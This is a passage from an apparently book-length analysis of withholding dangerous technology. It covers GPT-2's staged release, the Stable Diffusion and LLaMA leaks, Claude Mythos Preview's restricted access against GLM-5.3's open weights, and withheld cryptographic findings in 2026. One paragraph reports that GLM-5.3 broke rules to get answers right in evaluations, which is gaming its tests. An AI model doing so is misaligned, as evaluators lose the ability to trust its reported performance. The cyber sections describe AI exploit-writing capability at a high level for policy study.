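Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI watched for misuse, and four outside research groups studied the larger versions under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers thought GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

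By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence about the full model.

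### The laboratories that followed OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size version. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, had announced that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs in Israel thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk of fake news, but followed its lead out of respect. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and did not release the weights. Shevlane's source at OpenAI attributed Nvidia's decision to fear of bad publicity.

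The participants withheld their models collectively, without a formal agreement. They gave up little, because they could still publish papers about their models, and staff at Hugging Face assumed that OpenAI would soon release the full GPT-2 anyway. Shevlane argues that restraint was also easier for companies than for universities, because managers have more power to block an employee's paper than universities have to block a professor's.

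In May, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team published the training code and smaller versions, but sent the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, checked these researchers by looking up their names online. He thought the greatest danger was keeping such models from the people who could develop defences, a worry Commey shares.

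### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. He distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was withholding the model out of greed. The secrecy also made the project more attractive to him. "It was much cooler to do something scary", he told Shevlane. Outsiders could infer from the secrecy that the model was worth having, much as Flerov could infer the importance of fission research in 1942 from its absence in physics journals.

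Leahy spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online post that quotes him at length. Google gave him free computer time, which he valued at about $43,000. His copy was weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. Zellers thought Leahy had trained it on too little text.

Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, and two of GPT-2's creators talked to Leahy for about an hour. They told him more about possible misuse, but he still leaned towards publishing. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then argued that although releasing GPT-2 was unlikely to do much direct harm, researchers would one day build something truly dangerous, and by then they needed to be in the habit of letting one another delay a release. Leahy agreed and kept his copy private, though he still stood by most of his original case for publishing it.

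This closely matches what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Leahy explained his reasoning in public, listened to objections, and deferred to a norm while keeping his own opinion. It was not a demanding test, however, because a poor copy was easy to give up. A commenter under the post reports that Leahy agreed the gesture was symbolic and said this had affected his thinking.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its half-size version. *OpenGPT-2* argued that if two beginners could reproduce the model, many other people could too. It also argued that releasing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

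Their first argument, like Fouchier's about the flu papers, overlooks people such as spammers who could download a finished model but not train one.

The students estimated that one training run would cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had used $500,000 worth of free computing on ten versions, the first of which was the best, and that a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000. They compared their copy with the original by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The results were similar on most tests. According to Shevlane, the copy was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the half-size version.

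Gokaslan and Cohen were holdouts, since they had promised nothing to OpenAI. They emailed technical questions to GPT-2's creators but got no reply. They did not tell OpenAI's policy team about their plans, so Clark could not talk to them as he had to Leahy. Their copy was not strictly an independent discovery, because they worked from OpenAI's published paper and adapted Grover's code.

Google supplied the computers for both projects through a programme that gave researchers free access to its own chips. Gokaslan thought it wanted to show off the chips, which were for a while by far the easiest to train such models on. The Google team was happy to help but asked the two students to release their model quietly. Yet early the next year Google's own researchers withheld the weights of a chatbot because of its risks. A company can therefore be on both sides of a withholding effort, and any count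 of the parties has to include those who supply the resources.

### OpenAI's decision to publish

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the company reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the half-size version's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). It also cited the lack of evidence of misuse and the model's value to people building detectors. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it was following its original plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release.

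In private, however, the senior member of staff admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision. Several had appeared by then. In September the software company Salesforce had published a model slightly larger than GPT-2, arguing that scientists' own moratoriums could not adequately govern misuse. Zellers's team had released the largest Grover, on the grounds that similar models were already public. Cooperation in an assurance game breaks down this way, because each release gives the remaining parties less reason to wait. When OpenAI (2024) looked back on the decision for a US government agency, it mentioned only the absence of significant misuse.

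The GPT-2 case therefore combines two of the five endings. Holdouts gave the public an equivalent, and the original developer then chose to publish. The lead time, from the announcement to the students' release, was 189 days. Shevlane puts it at four to seven months, presumably depending on which model counts as similar. Shevlane also calls the staged release a partial success. It gave outside researchers time for a few studies, but nobody can show that it prevented any harm.

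In 2020 OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it, partly because it needed the income and partly because it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the weights. Training GPT-3 also took at least ten times as much computing as GPT-2, too much for students with a sponsor to replicate it. OpenAI now had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold the weights, and outsiders could no longer easily tell which one explained its decision.

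### Stable Diffusion

By 2022 developers also kept control of the leading image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 that April and Google announced Imagen in May, but neither company published the weights. DALL-E 2 had filters to stop people from making pictures of public figures or highly offensive material.

The start-up Stability AI planned from the beginning to release its own generator, Stable Diffusion, to everyone. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a first stage in which researchers could apply for the weights, and a public release soon after. Just over a thousand researchers got access in August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

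Stable Diffusion's weights leaked before Stability AI published them on 22 August 2022. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) puts the leak 12 days after the company first let people use the model on its servers. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan reportedly used the leaked copy to make pornographic fakes of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database's *Deepfaked celebrities*. The official download came with an adjustable filter and a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The model ran on an ordinary gaming computer with a good graphics card.

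Stability AI had no known agreement with OpenAI or Google, so it was a holdout from their restraint. The leak shortened only Stability AI's own staged release, probably by days. If Stable Diffusion counts as equivalent to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's lead was about four and a half months.

The company also had little to gain from withholding its model. It had no established product to protect, its collaborators were committed to open models, and it soon announced $101 million in funding. It closely matches the newcomer described earlier, which does better by publishing than by withholding, however much it trusts its rivals.

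### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in late February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody leaked them on 4chan. Meta had not decided to publish them, and no rival had caught up. Meta could not recall the leaked copies. That July, it openly released the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

Vetting applicants is a weak protection when there are many of them. If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the file on, the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients, about as many as had Stable Diffusion in its first stage, would be 63 per cent. Among 70, perhaps the number who read the H5N1 manuscripts, it would be 7 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but the risk per person would have to be extremely low for a secret to survive among 1,000 people.

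### Modest harms and cheap copies

The harms people feared from these models were modest beside a nuclear bomb or a pandemic. Stable Diffusion damaged people whose faces appeared in pornographic fakes, but nobody expected it to kill thousands. The unilateralist's curse is much weaker for obvious disasters than for mild harms, so the quick releases of 2019 and 2022 are poor evidence of whether anyone would release a model that every developer considered catastrophic. Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, revisited the GPT-2 decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing forecasts of harm to investments, where people can be right about what will happen and badly wrong about when.

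GPT-2 was also cheap to reproduce. Willison estimated that training a similar model cost around $20 by 2024, down from about $50,000 in 2019. A leading model in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so two students could not copy one even with a generous sponsor. Only well-funded developers can. Zhipu AI, for example, openly released GLM-5.3 in 2026 while Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos Preview.

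A high training cost doesn't make a model harder to leak, because copying the finished file costs almost nothing. But Stability AI and Meta had both given their weights to outsiders before the leaks. The leaks therefore show the risk of sharing weights with selected researchers, and are much weaker evidence about the risk to a company that keeps its weights on its own servers.

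## Claude Mythos Preview and the open release of GLM-5.3 in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do far more damage than GPT-2 or Stable Diffusion, and kept its weights on Anthropic's own servers. Less than five months later Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at breaking into software. This is the closest any AI case has come so far to a real test of whether companies can keep dangerous weights from the public.

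### Why Anthropic limited access

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. The model's skill at programming also made it good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in or take control. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had been in video software for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

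Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was a main reason for restricting it. In May Anthropic published results from ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages. Every language model tested could trigger the flaws, but an attacker must also make the victim's machine run code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos Preview did this for 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard did it at all, for two flaws and with the help of purpose-built software.

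Anthropic wrote that abilities like Mythos Preview's would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and it wanted defenders to fix what they could before then. In 2011, Paul Keim had similarly wanted vaccine developers to get a head start on the H5N1 papers. In the longer term, Anthropic aimed to sell models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone, once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

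Anthropic sells access to its models and would almost certainly not have published these weights anyway. By restricting access, it gave up the income from offering the model to all its customers. It also had a political motive, since it argued in the announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. But the case for caution didn't depend on trusting Anthropic's motives. On the day of the announcement, Willison, an independent developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

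Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its weights private, though the two rivals had no known agreement to do so. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, both in April. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, both companies make organisations register before they can use the models best at writing exploits.

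### What defenders did with the time

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview first. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

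This was selective sharing, which the US government had been unable to arrange for the H5N1 papers. It was much easier with a model, because the partners sent their requests to Anthropic's servers and never held a copy. Giving fifty more organisations access therefore did not add fifty places where the weights could leak, as it would have with LLaMA. Partners could still leak the flaws they found or misuse their access, but Anthropic could then cut them off.

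Anthropic also had to withhold some of its findings, since publishing a flaw before the software's developers have fixed it helps attackers. For many of the unfixed flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but anyone can later check that the two match. Anthropic could therefore prove afterwards what it had known in April, as the physicists of 1940 could with the dated manuscripts held by *Physical Review*.

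Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software by late September. The best-documented example is Mozilla's browser, Firefox. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, whereas Anthropic's previous model had found 22 security bugs in version 148, according to *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150*. The comparison is rough because the two versions did not contain the same bugs, but a twelvefold difference is hard to explain without a better tool.

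The reports had also improved. A few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly regarded AI bug reports as a nuisance, because a plausible but wrong report takes seconds to produce and hours to check. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the new reports as very good, and credits Mythos Preview and other models with helping its engineers fix an unprecedented number of hidden bugs. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted that public disclosures of vulnerabilities had risen sharply across the software industry after Mythos Preview appeared.

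The 10,000 figure counts flaws found. Fewer were fixed, and a fix protects nobody until users install it. The figure also doesn't show how many of the flaws defenders would have found anyway with models already on sale. Firefox and Linux users gained from the partners' work without doing anything, but a small company outside the scheme gained nothing for its own software.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

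Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June and quickly improved it to produce GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that both versions share the same base model, and that the company attributed all of the gains to more reinforcement learning and new artificial environments for it. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success.

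On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and began to offer it as a service, with tiered access for security partners. It held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that it needed the time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. It published the weights on 28 August under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

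In a news report on the launch, Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. The first two do not carry over to downloaded copies. Outside testers found the model's safeguards weak.

Two weeks gives partners time to scan some of their own code and a company time to finish its tests, but it is much too short to learn whether criminals will misuse a model. Z.ai named its period in advance and kept to it, whereas the risk-management profile for general-purpose AI recommends waiting to see whether harm emerges. Nobody outside the company knows whether a bad test result would have changed the release date.

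The delay added 14 days to the 129 that had passed since Anthropic's announcement, so the public could download a near-equivalent of Mythos Preview after 143 days. The first full-size public copy of GPT-2 appeared 189 days after that model was announced.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

The evidence on whether GLM-5.3 was equivalent to Mythos Preview comes largely from a comparison that Fasano and colleagues published on 29 September. In 410 attempts each to build a working exploit, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (about 12 per cent) and Mythos Preview 56 times (about 14 per cent). On a second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent.

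The first result is close to a tie. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by six or more successes a little over half the time. The second result is more likely to reflect a real difference, since GLM-5.3 succeeded only two-thirds as often. Even a 12 per cent success rate can be enough for an attacker, who can try again cheaply and needs only one working exploit.

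Anthropic competes with Z.ai and profits if customers and governments come to see free Chinese models as dangerous. That is a reason to be careful with Fasano and colleagues' judgements about how much the release helps attackers and how well Anthropic's own models resist misuse. The company's interest was mixed when it came to reporting GLM-5.3's raw ability, because doing so meant admitting that anyone could now download a model nearly as capable as one it had thought too capable to sell.

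Testers who don't sell a competing model also found GLM-5.3 strong. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, had it attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had completed none, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of an attack but then failed to carry its progress through the rest.

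Japan's AI Safety Institute also found rapid improvement, reporting on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai made this improvement in about two months.

In separate evaluations by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it got some answers right by breaking the rules. A test that checks only the final answer could therefore overstate its ability. This is less likely in exploit tests, because the exploit has to work, but it is still possible.

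### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Five months is the lead time for only one pair of models. To find out whether it is typical, testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

AISI published its figures in July, before GLM-5.3 existed. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, in two ways:

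- The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst with little security training to ones that call for ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's model about as well as one released five months before it.
- The second was a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in which the model had to carry an attack through 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released just under seven months before it.

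AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore combines a smaller gap on short tasks with a larger one on long attacks, rather than giving a margin of error. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not led in cyber ability even when new, so its gap there was more than seven months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and none of them had defenders.

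AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seemed to be closing, but AISI warned that it could not predict from its July result whether open models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Epoch AI published its figure in October, after GLM-5.3's release. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) used a single index of cyber ability, on which GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI tested a newer model on different tasks and compared it with closed models that had just improved unusually fast, so its figure doesn't mean that open developers had slowed down since July.

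It is also unclear how well Epoch AI's result agrees with Anthropic's. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same result as a comparison with the best closed models from six to seven months before late October, which would be March or April and fits Mythos Preview well. If the months should be counted from GLM-5.3's release, the model may be close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits and further behind on other cyber skills.

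Testers disagree on whether open models are further behind on cyber than on other abilities. The US centre CAISI, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), judged that model similar to a closed model from February 2026 in cyber ability, but only to one from December 2025 overall. Epoch AI finds that open models are further behind on cyber than in general, where the gap has averaged four months since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the general gap lower, at 93 days on 3 December for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model by that measure. The gap for Amazon's Ergo was 177 days.

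| Measurement | Open-weight model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests in 2025 | Models of January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best at each time | Overall | 4 months |
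| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 93 days |

A difference of two or three months between these figures is probably due more to the choice of tests than to the models. But all the figures are longer than a few weeks and far shorter than two years.

These estimates all somewhat understate lead time, because they measure it from a closed model's release rather than from when its developer first has it. Several Glasswing partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. If Anthropic had it by early March, its lead over the public was closer to six months than five.

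### A holdout that waited

Z.ai openly rejected Anthropic and OpenAI's approach. According to Baptista and Chen, it presented the launch of GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos, and argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have access to advanced cyber defence tools.

Yet the company voluntarily delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, and gave safety as the reason. It was therefore a different kind of holdout from Stability AI, whose staged release in 2022 was mostly a matter of logistics, and from Joliot-Curie, who refused any delay. By waiting, the company accepted that a delay can be worthwhile, so anyone who wanted a longer one would be arguing with it about the length, which is easier than arguing about the principle.

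Commercial interests would still limit the effect of such an argument, since Z.ai may resemble the newcomer described earlier, which gains more by publishing than from everyone staying silent. Waiting would also have become commercially riskier over time, since another developer might have released a similar model first. In July, AISI already expected the weights of Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model, to be released by the end of the month.

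Even if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3's weights entirely, it might not have gained much time. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, and Z.ai reached GLM-5.3's abilities by training the same base model further. Another company with enough computing power could have tried the same. The most important decision may therefore have been the June release of GLM-5.2, a less alarming model whose weights Z.ai is not known to have delayed.

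Anthropic may also have helped its rivals a little. Every other developer learned from the announcement of Mythos Preview that a language model could build sophisticated exploits, much as other virologists learned from Fouchier's lecture in Malta that H5N1 could spread between ferrets. Developers could then measure their own progress with public tests such as ExploitBench, on which Z.ai published its scores. But the gap AISI measured suggests that an open-weight equivalent would have arrived within months anyway, and defenders could hardly have prepared without the announcement.

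### The dispute over harm

The release of GLM-5.3 was an instance of the unilateralist's curse only if it did more harm than good, and people who follow the subject closely disagree about whether it did.

Fasano and colleagues think the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. On 17 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills. OpenAI also competes with Z.ai, but some of the concern came earlier and from elsewhere. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that a weaker model on a criminal's own computers could be worse than a stronger one on Anthropic's servers, because nobody can watch how the criminal uses it. He pointed out that most cybercriminals are not limited by any one task, so a model that helps with many tasks could matter more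 than one that is brilliant at writing exploits.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that criminals were interested in GLM-5.2, but that researchers thought the AI-made attacks they had seen so far were poor.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, made the sceptical case most directly. In a post published more than a month after the weights came out, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold people feared and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also said that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had become an open-weight model in April. In his view, there would have been more attacks, but they would have continued existing trends at a faster pace rather than caused a sudden jump in risk. He added that those who warned of crippling harm had made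 a prediction that events could prove wrong.

A run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October". The affected software included PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He also doubted his choice of the word "fine", since the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost.

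Black October is weak evidence against GLM-5.3 in particular. A disclosure shows that somebody found a flaw, but not whether they used an AI model or which one, and the finder is often a researcher who wants the flaw fixed. Lambert also noticed more reported hacks, but the increase does not show what tools the attackers used.

Lambert's argument has two larger weaknesses. One is that outsiders would often see little evidence of harm even if there were some. A company that hosts a model can search its records for misuse, but nobody has such records for a downloaded copy, and a victim can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Suppose ten serious attacks had relied on GLM-5.3 by the end of October, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being publicly traced to it by then. The chance that none would have been traced is 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, but nine weeks with little public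 evidence of harm do not rule out a good deal of it. They do count against the most dramatic forecasts, because a collapse of banking or power systems would have been hard to miss.

The other weakness is that the quiet autumn can't show that an open release in the spring would have been equally quiet. When GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, the makers of the main browsers and operating systems had been using Mythos Preview to hunt for flaws for more than four months, whereas in April they had barely begun. If little happened in September, that head start may be part of the reason. A similar objection applies to a point that Epoch AI discusses, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could watch for misuse and ban users.

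Defenders can lose their head start again at the last step. Open-source projects such as Firefox often publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads the code can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases before the update had shipped, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert replies that an exploit is only one part of an attack, since a criminal would still have to lure people to a website that contained it. That is true, but criminals already know how to do that, and the exploit used to be the part that needed rare skill. One remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

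Some evidence also supports the case that GLM-5.3 helps defenders. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside the model. eWeek reports that the company listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. This is the company's own count, like Anthropic's 10,000. Open models are also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A three-person security team that could not get into Project Glasswing could afford to run such a model on its own code without sending that code to anyone. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders too.

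How much this matters depends on who was still waiting for a capable model in August. Commey's simulations suggest that withholding a model helps most when it keeps the model from low-skilled opportunists, and least when it mainly delays ordinary defenders. Mythos Preview's restricted release kept the model from both groups. On 6 October, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Anthropic opened a larger programme through which security professionals can apply for three levels of access to its newer, stronger models, including Mythos 5.1.

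## Cryptographic weaknesses withheld by two AI laboratories in 2026

Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld a discovery rather than a model. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the findings in a joint statement and said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. The case is still in progress, and many of the details come from anonymous sources, so some may be wrong.

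### What the weaknesses put at risk

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most common methods, uses multiplication. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but working back from 3,233 to the two prime numbers takes longer. Nobody is publicly known to be able to find the primes behind the 617-digit numbers that RSA commonly uses. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different calculation with the same property. Both methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

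Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed, so a mathematical shortcut could weaken them at any time. In September, Pimpale (2026) argued publicly in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might find such a shortcut.

The two companies did not name the affected methods. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The secret is therefore probably a shortcut that still needs too much computing power to work as an attack.

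### A week of announcements

The laboratories had been discussing their progress privately with the US government since the summer, and VandeHei reports that the secret held for months. The secrecy misled informed outsiders. On 28 November, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, mentioned speculation that AI laboratories were withholding dangerous results and gave a reason to doubt it.

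Two days later Anthropic published separate findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the newest encryption standards. Its models had found a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government. The company was therefore publishing one set of cryptographic results while withholding another, and only the withheld set affected systems already in use.

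On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to newer cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster move. A mathematical cryptographer interviewed for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

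On 3 December the Financial Times reported that the warning was due to unpublished findings at the two companies, and the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause their cryptography research. The joint statement of 5 December was partly an attempt to limit the damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic few days in which cryptocurrency prices plunged and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

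### What the NSA asked for, and what the companies agreed to

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the work and confine any further research to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the newspaper's story. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all the laboratories had complied. Reuters reported the same day, citing two anonymous sources, that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had stopped its own cryptography research in November. The Reuters story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also says that OpenAI had paused.

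The two companies publicly agreed to less than this. They said on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They announced no pause, although Reuters' sources said they were observing one, and they cited with approval an argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

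Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If they became compulsory, voluntary withholding would turn into state secrecy, as it did with fission.

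It is already hard to say how voluntary the restraint is. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company that may need the agency's goodwill to release its next model has a strong reason to agree to a request, even when no law requires it to.

### Secrecy until the old methods are gone

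The remedy for these weaknesses, post-quantum cryptography, already exists. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes it as a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could in theory solve the mathematical problems that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography rely on. The methods run on ordinary computers. The companies said their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute, because those standards rely on different mathematics.

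Moving to the new methods means finding and replacing every use of the old ones in a system. The two main functions to update are key establishment, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update is genuine. Software updates can make much of this change, but some devices have the signature check built into their hardware, and their owners may have to replace those devices.

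Most of the secrets in the earlier cases, including Szilard's, had no natural end. But a method for breaking RSA loses much of its value to an attacker once nobody uses RSA, so it mainly needs to stay secret until then. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected replacing the old cryptographic methods in their own systems to take several more years. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

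An executive order of June 2026 requires the government to replace quantum-vulnerable key establishment in its most important systems by 31 December 2030 and quantum-vulnerable signatures by 31 December 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Matishak and Martin add that agencies have until 2035 to complete the transition.

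The chance that the secret lasts that long depends on how quickly somebody else could find the weaknesses. The table uses the rate of 10 per cent a year suggested earlier for important papers and an invented rate of 50 per cent a year. The higher rate may be closer to the truth because two laboratories have already found the weaknesses within months.

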